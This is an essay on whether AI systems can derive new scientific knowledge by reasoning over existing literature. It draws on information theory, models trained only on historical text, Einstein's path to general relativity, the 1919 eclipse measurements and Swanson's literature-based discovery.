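Many other laws would produce the same pixels. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the apple might have an unseen property like electric charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose an object outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. This is true, but it isn't the simplest explanation of a few frames.

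The AI also couldn't tell how gravity changes with distance. The Earth's centre is about 6,371 km away, so under an inverse-square law the acceleration increases by only 2/6,371,000, or 0.00003%, as the apple falls one metre. Under an inverse-cube law it would increase by 0.00005%. In either case the apple would be less than half a micrometre from where it would be under constant acceleration. If the webcam's picture is 480 pixels high and shows one metre, each pixel covers about two millimetres, which is thousands of times too coarse.

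The relativistic corrections are smaller still, around one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. Astronomers found evidence for general relativity in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passed close to the Sun. Titotal then revealed that the apple and grass in his post were computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced either theory from those graphics would have been wrong about how they were made.

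Yudkowsky's defenders have some good answers. The difference between the falls that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict is too small for a webcam to detect, so any preference for Newton has to come from simplicity. Einstein's equation is hard to calculate with, but it is short in the language of curved geometry, and an AI that knew this mathematics well might not find it much more complicated than Newton's law. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly is spread over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. Besides the apple's motion, real photographs contain shadows and refraction in drops of water, which might lead the AI to a theory of light, and relativity grew out of a theory of light.

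These answers make it more plausible that the AI would think of general relativity, but they don't provide evidence for the theory. The frames don't show that gravity varies with distance, and a webcam records only the total red, green and blue light at each point, which is much less information than a spectrum. Preferring short programs might count against both theories. A program that reproduces the video must also describe the camera, the apple and the light, and one with false laws of physics might do this in fewer lines.

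Bayes' theorem shows why thinking for longer wouldn't solve the problem:

odds after the frames = odds before the frames × P(frames | general relativity) / P(frames | Newton)

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the last fraction is 1. This is the simplest form of underdetermination. If the AI considered general relativity a thousand times less likely than Newton's theory before it saw the apple, it should still do so after three frames or three million.

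Titotal's criticism therefore does not refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, but that claim is weak. An AI with enough computing power could list every short equation, including general relativity, but three frames would not show that general relativity was the right one. Einstein had far more evidence than three frames, and so does an LLM that has read about Cavendish's balance and Mercury's orbit. Existing papers can help settle an open question only if something in them would have been different had the answer been different.

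### A ceiling on what thinking can add

Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality. The theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two things, written *I*, is the average number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the inequality as follows. Let *W* be the feature of the world that someone wants to know, *X* the data that people collected, and *Y* anything computed from *X*. Then:

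*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

A chain of reasoning based only on the literature processes that literature without adding new data, so it can't contain more information about the world than the literature does. Chodrow draws the practical lesson in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) that processing can't replace enough relevant data.

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a version of the proof. Someone who learns both *X* and *Y* gets the same total information about *W* in either order. If *X* comes first, *Y* adds nothing because it was computed from *X*, so the total is *I*(*X*; *W*). If *Y* comes first, the total is *I*(*Y*; *W*) plus whatever *X* adds, which can't be negative. So *I*(*Y*; *W*) can't be larger than *I*(*X*; *W*).

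Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, an experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time, and one report in ten states the opposite of what the experiment found. A report is right about the drug if the experiment's result and the reporting of it are both correct or both wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The experiment provides about 0.28 of the one bit needed to settle whether the drug works, and the report provides about 0.17.

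A reader who has only the report can believe it and be right 74% of the time, or believe the opposite and be right 26% of the time. The reader can also ignore the report and always give the same answer, which is right half the time. Any line of thought, however long and clever, ends in one of these policies or a mixture of them, so no reader can do better than 74%. More evidence raises the ceiling, but only if it is partly independent:

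| What the reader has | Highest possible chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One report of one experiment | 74% |
| Five copies of the same report | 74% |
| Five independent reports of one experiment | 79% |
| The result of one experiment | 80% |
| One report from each of five independent experiments | 89% |
| The results of five independent experiments | 94% |

When several experiments test the same claim, the best policy is to go with the majority. If each of five independent experiments has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 94%. A machine can reach 94% by reading alone, but only if five teams have already done the experiments and reported them. If only the first experiment had been done, reading more papers about it would never get the machine past 80%.

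*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the same reasoning to LLMs that diagnose pupils' mistakes in algebra. Diagnosis is difficult when different misunderstandings lead to the same answer. For example, a pupil who answers 4 when asked for 2² may be squaring the number or doubling it. A long chain of thought based only on the question and the answer adds no information about which the pupil did. Asking for 3² would distinguish the two, because a pupil who doubles will answer 6 instead of 9.

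LLMs can also think longer and still fall short of the ceiling. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 models factual questions without letting them look anything up. When o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning, its accuracy hardly changed. Some models gave more wrong answers, mostly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. One of them first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then became fairly sure as it kept reasoning, but it was wrong.

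That test suits the theory particularly well because nobody can work out an arbitrary date they never learned. Thinking did help Claude Opus 5.5 predict the results of machine-learning experiments, where much of the answer was implicit in the code. Zhao and colleagues also found that switching on a model's reasoning mode could help, even if letting it reason for longer added little. The models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may use their knowledge better, but they can't recall facts they never learned.

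### Information that is there but hard to use

The data processing inequality limits what even a reasoner with unlimited computing power can learn from fixed data, but it doesn't show how far below that limit scientists are now. In the drug example, a reader reaches the limit by believing the report. With millions of papers, nobody comes close to working out everything the data imply.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, the standard theory of information, an encrypted message can contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else, the encrypted message is nearly useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how much a piece of data improves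 the best predictions that someone can make with a particular set of methods, *V*:

usable information = lowest expected error without the data − lowest expected error with the data

Both errors are for predictions made with methods in *V*, and a prediction's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If *V* contains ordinary ways of reading text but no way of breaking codes, decrypting a message raises its usable information from almost nothing to a great deal, without anyone intercepting another message.

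Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it isn't one, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure and doesn't apply to the new measure. Either way, the decrypted message can't reveal a plan that had no effect on the original.

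Finzi and colleagues proposed a related measure called epiplexity. They start from the idea that someone who understands a set of data can describe it briefly, by giving a program that captures its patterns and then listing the details the program fails to predict. Of the programs that run within a given time, they choose the one that makes the whole description shortest. Epiplexity is the length of that program, and it measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can find. The remaining details look random to that observer, though someone with more computing time might find patterns in them.

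The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton updated a row of 64 cells, each on or off, 48 times by a fixed rule. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule, the models learned to predict the result almost at once. With another, they made no progress, and the output was effectively random to them. With a third, they kept improving with more computing power, because the rule produced patterns that took a lot of computation to learn. All three rules were about equally short, so someone who knows only such a rule can still have a great deal to discover by computing.

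AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is an even clearer example. It reached superhuman strength at chess without studying any human games. In a sense, everything it learned was implicit in the rules, as a theorem is implicit in the axioms, but reading the rules of chess doesn't teach a person how to beat a grandmaster.

These examples are a strong objection to the idea that thinking about old data is worthless. However, the experimenters had the complete rules of each automaton and AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess, whereas nobody has the complete rules of a human cell. If biologists knew them, a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle work out what a new drug would do. Without them, the computer also has to find out which of many possible rules is correct, and calculating the consequences of each one won't show that unless somebody has observed something that fits one and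 not the others.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes more computing as improving access to the information people already have, and more observation as changing what information there is. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for physics, between what is theoretically present in the data and what a system with limited resources can extract from it.

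Usually nobody knows whether a question needs more computation or more evidence. An encrypted message is an extreme case in which computation is enough. More computation wouldn't help with the hospital records that couldn't show whether a drug worked, because a calculation simple enough to do by hand already extracts everything they contain about its effect. Yudkowsky is right that a limit can exist and still be far above anything people have achieved, but even a very large literature may lack the evidence a particular question needs, just as a billion bits about apples may include none about the drug encainide.

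### Prior knowledge and simplicity

The 74% ceiling applies to a reader who starts from even odds. Suppose instead that the reader has good reason to be 90% confident that the drug works, perhaps because similar drugs do. A negative report lowers the odds from 9:1 to about 3:1, so the reader should still be 76% confident that it works. The reader will therefore answer yes whether the report is positive or negative, and will be right 90% of the time.

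This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the reader's background knowledge is also data, including somebody's observations of the similar drugs. A machine that has read much of the literature starts with far more of this knowledge than any human, and can often make a good guess from a single new result. But if the background findings are wrong, as many published findings are, its confidence will be misplaced.

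A preference for simple hypotheses is harder to trace back to observations. Everyone needs one to make predictions, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and someone with no preference among them couldn't predict the next point. Solomonoff induction makes the preference exact by halving a hypothesis's initial weight for every extra bit in its program, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

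The length of a program depends on the programming language. Finzi and colleagues mention the standard result that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. If that number is 100, the choice of language hardly matters when one hypothesis has an advantage of thousands of bits in explaining the data, but the choice can decide between two hypotheses that explain the data equally well. So there may be no neutral answer to whether Newton's theory or Einstein's is simpler. A physicist's sense of simplicity is more useful than an arbitrary choice of language, but physicists developed it partly by seeing which kinds of theory had worked before.

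Even if preferring simpler hypotheses usually works, it can fail in a particular case, as it did when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan. Simplicity is a good guide to which hypothesis to test first, but relying on it instead of testing is risky when much depends on the answer.

### Galileo's tied stones

Thought experiments are the hardest case for premise 3, because physicists sometimes seem to learn how nature works by imagining something. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo considered the view, which he attributed to Aristotle, that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at four, and someone ties them together. The small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone, so it should also fall at more than eight. Galileo concluded that the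 two stones must fall at the same speed.

The philosopher James Robert Brown argued in *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991) that Galileo gained new knowledge of nature without any new observations. Brown holds that laws of nature are relations between abstract properties, and that people can sometimes grasp them directly, much as he thinks mathematicians grasp facts about numbers. He accepted that these insights can be mistaken. If he is right, a sufficiently good thinker might discover laws of physics that no existing observation supports.

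John Norton, a philosopher of science, disagreed. He held that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument with picturesque details, and that its premises come from experience or from assumptions people may not notice they are making. The conclusion can be new to everyone, like the result of a long calculation, but it is only as reliable as the premises and the reasoning steps.

Galileo's example supports Norton. One can conclude that all bodies fall equally fast only by assuming that nothing except weight could affect their speed. In air this is false, as a falling feather shows, and it could have been false in a vacuum as well. Suppose gravity accelerated lead at 10 metres per second squared and copper at 9. Equal masses of lead and copper tied together would accelerate at 9.5, without contradiction, because the acceleration would depend on the material and not on the total weight. Electric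 forces do work like this. In an electric field, two objects with different amounts of charge per kilogram accelerate differently, and tying them together gives an acceleration in between.

So Galileo's reasoning couldn't rule out a world in which lead falls faster than copper. Physicists have had to measure whether different materials fall alike, and they are still testing this. In 2022 the MICROSCOPE satellite team reported that titanium and platinum in orbit fell at the same rate to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

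Brown can reply that Galileo was right long before anyone could measure so precisely, and that people who follow his argument feel they have seen something about falling bodies. But Le Verrier was just as convinced that Vulcan existed, and without measurements nobody could have told which of them to believe.

The argument about the tied stones showed, without a new experiment, that three claims can't all be true: a heavier stone always falls faster, a slower stone always holds back a faster one tied to it, and the tied pair counts as a single heavy body. A machine that read every paper might find many such contradictions between accepted claims. Each would prove that at least one of the claims was false, but logic alone wouldn't show which one. An Aristotelian could have kept the claim that heavier stones fall faster by denying that two stones joined by a string are one body, and settling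 the matter would have required dropping stones.

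## Models trained only on old texts

Researchers can test premise 3 by training a model only on texts written before a discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version in February 2026. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as suggesting "training an AI system with a knowledge cut off at 1911" and then seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The newspaper called this the "Einstein test". Hassabis would take success as proof of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human.

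The difficulty depends heavily on the cutoff year. By the end of 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and a prediction that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on those papers would be completing a theory, general relativity, that he had already partly developed.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to forget the last century doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of that period, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers therefore have to train new models from scratch on old text.

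### Small models with little to read

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis as an attempt at Hassabis's test. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and gave it four physics problems.

Hla's prompts supplied the experimental observations that the model was supposed to explain. A correct answer would therefore show that the model could infer something from data, not that it could do without data. The prompts also made the task easier, because someone who knew the answers had picked out the few observations that mattered. Einstein had to decide for himself that the equal fall of different bodies was an important clue, although physicists had known about it for centuries. A more generous test would let the model obtain any measurement that people could have made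 at the time, but the model would then in effect have a laboratory, and the test would no longer show what it could learn from reading alone.

The best-documented model of this kind is Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents, and describe it in *Introducing talkie* as the largest such model they know of. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a third model, TypewriterLM, and compared all three with a small modern model, Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right.

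| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. If it can't do school science, its failure to derive relativity would be almost no evidence about what a stronger model could do. The questions are modern, which puts models trained on old texts at a slight disadvantage. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on web text, with the same design and amount of computing as Talkie. It did better than Talkie on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

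Qwen3-4B beat Talkie with less than a third as many parameters, so size isn't the only problem. Another problem is that software has to transcribe the old texts from scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. In the Talkie team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

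These models also haven't read what Einstein read. Library books make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text, and the collection of Royal Society papers makes up 0.13%. TypewriterLM's text is in English and Talkie's mostly is, but Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering published in German. The Talkie team thinks it can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far weaker than the best models of 2026. A library from 1911 may therefore have too little text to train a language model well, even if it contains enough evidence for a physicist.

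A programming test suggests that Talkie can go slightly beyond what it has read. The team showed it several short programs in Python, a language invented decades after 1930, and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One example encoded a message by moving each letter forward five places, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The team took this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. Larger models in the same series did better, but still far worse than models trained on web text.

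### Leakage of later knowledge

An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can still give some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but the filter missed some.

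Later knowledge can get into the training data when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old one. The most accurate transcription software uses AI models that sometimes insert modern facts into the text, so the Talkie team avoided it. Luo and colleagues mention another historical model that writes "Digitized by Google".

Training a model to answer questions also risks making it more modern. The Talkie team began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the model's answers. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes the model's behaviour somewhat modern. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building the training answers almost entirely from words in a passage published before 1913 and adding only function words from a short list, such as "the"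 and "this".

Researchers look for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of later events, much as the BrainBench researchers did with neuroscience abstracts. Talkie predicted descriptions of events after 1930 less well than those of earlier events, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues ran the same test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models predicted less well after their cutoff dates, whereas a modern model's accuracy changed little across the period.

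This is good evidence that the filtering mostly works, but an average over thousands of events can't show that a particular fact is missing. One footnote explaining that mass curves space could spoil the Einstein test without noticeably changing the average. So if a model produced general relativity, researchers would have to search its training text for such a footnote.

### Reasoning or copying

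Even a perfectly dated collection might contain an earlier version of the answer. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published the same formula for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion that Einstein later derived. Gerber based it on a doubtful argument about gravity travelling at the speed of light. A model that had read his paper could give the right figure for Mercury without working out any of Einstein's theory.

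Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that outsiders usually can't tell whether an LLM has reasoned its way to a result or reproduced someone else's without credit. The source may be in another language or use different terms, which would make it hard to find even in a searchable collection. Most companies don't publish their training data. A user may ask a model about a result, be told that it couldn't be found anywhere, and then announce it as new. Mossel wants anyone who claims a discovery by AI to publish the training code, the training data, the model and the full record of prompts and answers. Without the prompts, readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the user.

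Copying doesn't make a result less reliable, but whether a model copied its answer matters a great deal for predicting what models could discover, because a model that only retrieves forgotten answers will fail on problems whose answers nobody has written down. Retrieval and reasoning also aren't always separate. A model might take a formula from one paper and use it to solve a problem in another, and Mossel's two categories may not cover this.

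Instead of removing the answer from the training data, *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, disguises the question. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. This prevents a model from simply matching keywords, but the model might still recognise the problem, just as a physicist might recognise relativity in a puzzle about clocks on trains.

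Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, avoided the problem by inventing laws of physics. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object moves only while something pushes it. Another, Decay World, has several unfamiliar laws. A third uses Aristotle's physics, which the models had certainly read about, along with centuries of criticism of it. Zhang described 10 to 12 phenomena from each world in everyday language and asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer rules, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations.

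The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the size wrong by reverting to real physics. When Zhang asked them to review their own work, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one. Fifteen runs per world is a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But these were leading models with far more training than Talkie, so their failures are more informative than GPT-1900's.

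The 6 passes in the first world show that current models can sometimes infer an unfamiliar law from a list of observations and use it correctly. But someone had chosen the observations, as with Hla's problems, and Zhang could mark the predictions only because the laws were already written down.

### What Einstein had before 1915

People often cite general relativity as a discovery made by pure thought. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) treats it as a case in which observations were scarce, and argues that LLMs lack the ability it required, which is to invent a new explanation. Someone optimistic about machine reasoning could say the same history suggests that a good enough thinker needs very little data.

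However, Einstein had more evidence than this suggests. Zhang lists the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, the way bodies behave in free fall, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Some of these observations were extremely precise. By 1889 the physicist Loránd Eötvös had compared the pull of gravity on different materials with a sensitive balance, and found no difference as large as one part in 20 million.

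Newton's theory allowed for all objects falling at the same rate but didn't explain why they do. Einstein reasoned that because they do, a person in a falling lift would feel weightless and, if the lift were small enough, could not detect gravity by any experiment inside it. Gravity might therefore be a feature of space and time rather than a force like magnetism. He spent eight years turning this idea into equations, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry he needed.

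The old data on Mercury helped him choose between candidates. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of the theory would turn Mercury's orbit by an extra 18 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had measured about 43. The final theory gives:

extra turn per orbit = 6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit's long axis and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds a century. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

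This is a strong example of what can be learned by reasoning from old observations. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit since Le Verrier, who attributed it to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, and no new observations of Mercury were needed. A machine that had produced both of Einstein's theories could have rejected the first by reading the published observations.

But the evidence left room for other theories. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had proposed a mathematically much simpler one in which bodies also fall at the same rate. It didn't explain Mercury's extra motion, but the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had attributed that to dust near the Sun, so someone who accepted his explanation could keep Nordström's theory. Nordström's theory also differed from Einstein's on whether gravity bends light, which nobody had measured.

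### The eclipse of 1919

According to general relativity, light that just grazes the Sun bends by 4*GM*/(*c*²*R*), or 1.75 arcseconds, where *R* is the Sun's radius. If light were a stream of particles obeying Newton's laws, the angle would be half as large, and in Nordström's theory it would be zero.

Einstein had predicted roughly the half value in 1911, before he realised that space is curved as well as time. German astronomers went to Crimea to test the prediction at the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned them. If they had succeeded, they would probably have found that he was wrong. A model with a 1911 cutoff that followed the best paper on the subject would have predicted the same wrong value.

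Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised two British expeditions for the eclipse of May 1919, one to Sobral in Brazil and one to the island of Príncipe off West Africa. The astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night.

| | Bending at the Sun's edge, in arcseconds |
|---|---|
| Nordström's theory | 0 |
| Newton's laws, with light as particles | 0.87 |
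| General relativity | 1.75 |
| Sobral, smaller telescope | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Príncipe | 1.61 ± 0.30 |
| Sobral, larger telescope | 0.93 |

The third measurement was closer to Newton's prediction, but the astronomers gave it little weight because the star images were blurred, probably by the Sun's heat distorting a mirror. Critics later suspected them of discarding an inconvenient result. In 1979 astronomers remeasured those photographs with modern equipment and got 1.55 ± 0.34, which supports the original decision. The astronomers in 1919 based that decision on their judgement of the instrument, which a reader with only the three numbers could not have done.

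Newton's and Einstein's theories predicted the same three frames of a falling apple but different photographs of the eclipse. At the time, a margin of error usually meant the range within which half of such measurements would fall. If the Príncipe team used it that way, their result alone is about four times as likely under general relativity as under the Newtonian prediction of half the deflection. The measurements from the smaller telescope at Sobral favoured general relativity much more strongly.

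Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes the eclipse, a real prediction, from Mercury's orbit, which Einstein explained after the fact. Bayes' theorem doesn't depend on whether the theory or the observation came first, and the Mercury figure was a much more precise test. But a theorist who already knows an observation can keep changing a theory until it fits. Einstein used Mercury to reject one version of his theory, which he couldn't have done with eclipse photographs that nobody had taken yet. An LLM that has read all the existing data could fit a theory to any of it, so new observations are an especially useful check on its ideas.

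Einstein's equations also had consequences that he didn't accept. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts how he found in 1917 that they did not allow a static universe filled with matter. He believed the universe was static, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to keep it that way. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are moving away, which a bolder reasoner might have predicted from the original equations in 1917. But in 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, and most now include a cosmological constant after all. Thinking about the equations could not have shown whether to include the constant.

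Physicists trying to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics are in a harder position than Einstein was. According to Science 2.0, they have several elaborate theories but no experimental evidence to choose between them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that if AI systems could rediscover old theories without being given the answers, but still found no comparable new ones, this might be partly because the remaining theories are too complicated or impossible to test.

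In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the approach reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Even if the calculations are correct, they match what physicists already believed, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

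## New findings assembled from published papers

Combining published findings is easier for a machine than inventing a theory of gravity. Two papers may each contain half of an answer, and the first reader to see both could learn something no scientist knows. This is the best reason to reject the strong version of Kelly's argument, that reading can never produce new empirical knowledge.

Sometimes pooling published results is enough to produce a new finding. Most heart attacks begin when a clot blocks an artery to the heart, and the drug streptokinase dissolves clots. Between 1959 and 1988 researchers ran 33 trials of it, many of them too small to give a clear answer. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled the trials in date order, adding one at a time. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of dying were already about a quarter lower with the drug (an odds ratio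 of 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.92). The next 25 trials, with another 34,542 patients, hardly changed the estimate. Most textbooks did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs for routine use until the late 1980s.

Lau's team had the advantage of hindsight. Recalculating after every trial also makes a significant result by luck more likely, so a careful reader in 1973 might have wanted one more large trial, but would not have needed 25. Nearly all the observations needed to settle the question were in print, and an LLM that had collected them could have come close to establishing that the drug saves lives.

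### Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was interested in what papers on different subjects jointly imply when their authors don't read each other. In 1986 he called this "undiscovered public knowledge". If some papers report that A affects B, others report that B affects C, and none mentions A and C together, someone who reads both groups can propose that A affects C.

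Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers and toes, turning the skin white and painful. Medical papers reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and that their platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, clumped too easily. Nutrition papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson found no paper that proposed fish oil for Raynaud's, so he proposed it himself. In a later note, he called the two groups of papers "logically related noninteractive literatures".

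There could be many such connections. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, far more than people could ever compare, but most pairs have nothing useful in common. If a disease has 100 known features, and 100 substances affect each feature, a search produces up to 10,000 candidates. Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help people search for links through shared words. An LLM can also use what the papers say about those words, which should help it discard more of the useless candidates.

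However, A need not affect C just because A affects B and B affects C. The same is true of correlations. If A and B have a correlation of *r*₁, and B and C have a correlation of *r*₂, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in this range:

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)]

If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so more of A might even go with less of C. The two published correlations guarantee a positive one between A and C only if *r*₁² + *r*₂² is more than 1, for example if both are above 0.71. Few correlations in medicine or psychology are that strong, and the median in SCORE's original studies was 0.25. A reader who assumes that A is related to C only through B can multiply the two correlations of 0.6 to get 0.36, but the precision comes from the assumption, as it did with the hospital records.

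The drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial fitted Swanson's pattern well, since they suppressed the extra heartbeats associated with sudden death, but they raised the death rate.

In a double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989), 32 patients were randomly assigned to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed cold-induced attacks, but only in patients with no underlying disease. In this group, 5 of the 11 patients on fish oil had no attack during the later cold tests, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. If the two oils worked equally well, chance would produce a difference at least this large in favour of fish oil about 12% of the time. Blood pressure measured in the patients' cold fingers also favoured fish oil, so the trial is encouraging, but it is too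 small to settle whether fish oil helps.

Swanson wrote that the trial supported his main point, that unconnected literatures are a potential source of new knowledge. It does, although the doctors gave much the same reason for expecting a benefit and may have thought of it without him. The papers he combined had suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and the trial suggested that it helps some of them. One good result can't show how often the method works. In 1988 Swanson linked migraine to a lack of magnesium through 11 intermediate topics. Of two placebo-controlled trials in 1996, one found that magnesium reduced attacks and the other found no benefit.

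### Lee and Yang's search for a missing test

A reader can also discover that nobody has tested something everyone believes. In the mid-1950s physicists assumed that the laws of nature don't distinguish left from right, so the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. They called this the conservation of parity, and had good evidence for it in electromagnetism and in the strong force that holds nuclei together. But two particles, then known as theta and tau, seemed to have the same mass and lifetime, although one decayed into two particles and the other into three. If parity was conserved, theta and tau could not be the same particle.

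In 1956 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang went through the published experiments on the weak force, which is responsible for these decays and for beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. There were many such experiments, but none of those they examined tested parity. To see why, suppose that all the nuclei in a sample spin around the same axis. The number of electrons that fly off at an angle θ to this axis is proportional to:

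1 + α cos θ

A mirror perpendicular to the spin axis reverses an electron's direction along the axis but not the nucleus's spin. If parity is conserved, equal numbers of electrons must therefore fly in each direction, so α must be zero. In earlier experiments the nuclei pointed in random directions, so cos θ averaged to zero and α dropped out of the result whatever its value. Physicists would have recorded the same data whether or not parity was conserved, so more experiments of that kind could not have settled the question.

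Lee and Yang proposed lining up the nuclei of radioactive cobalt. Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University and a team at the National Bureau of Standards did this by cooling the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero in a magnetic field. More electrons came out against the direction of the nuclear spin than along it, which showed that parity was not conserved. The difference disappeared as the cobalt warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. Many physicists were astonished, including Wolfgang Pauli, who had been willing to bet a large sum on the opposite result.

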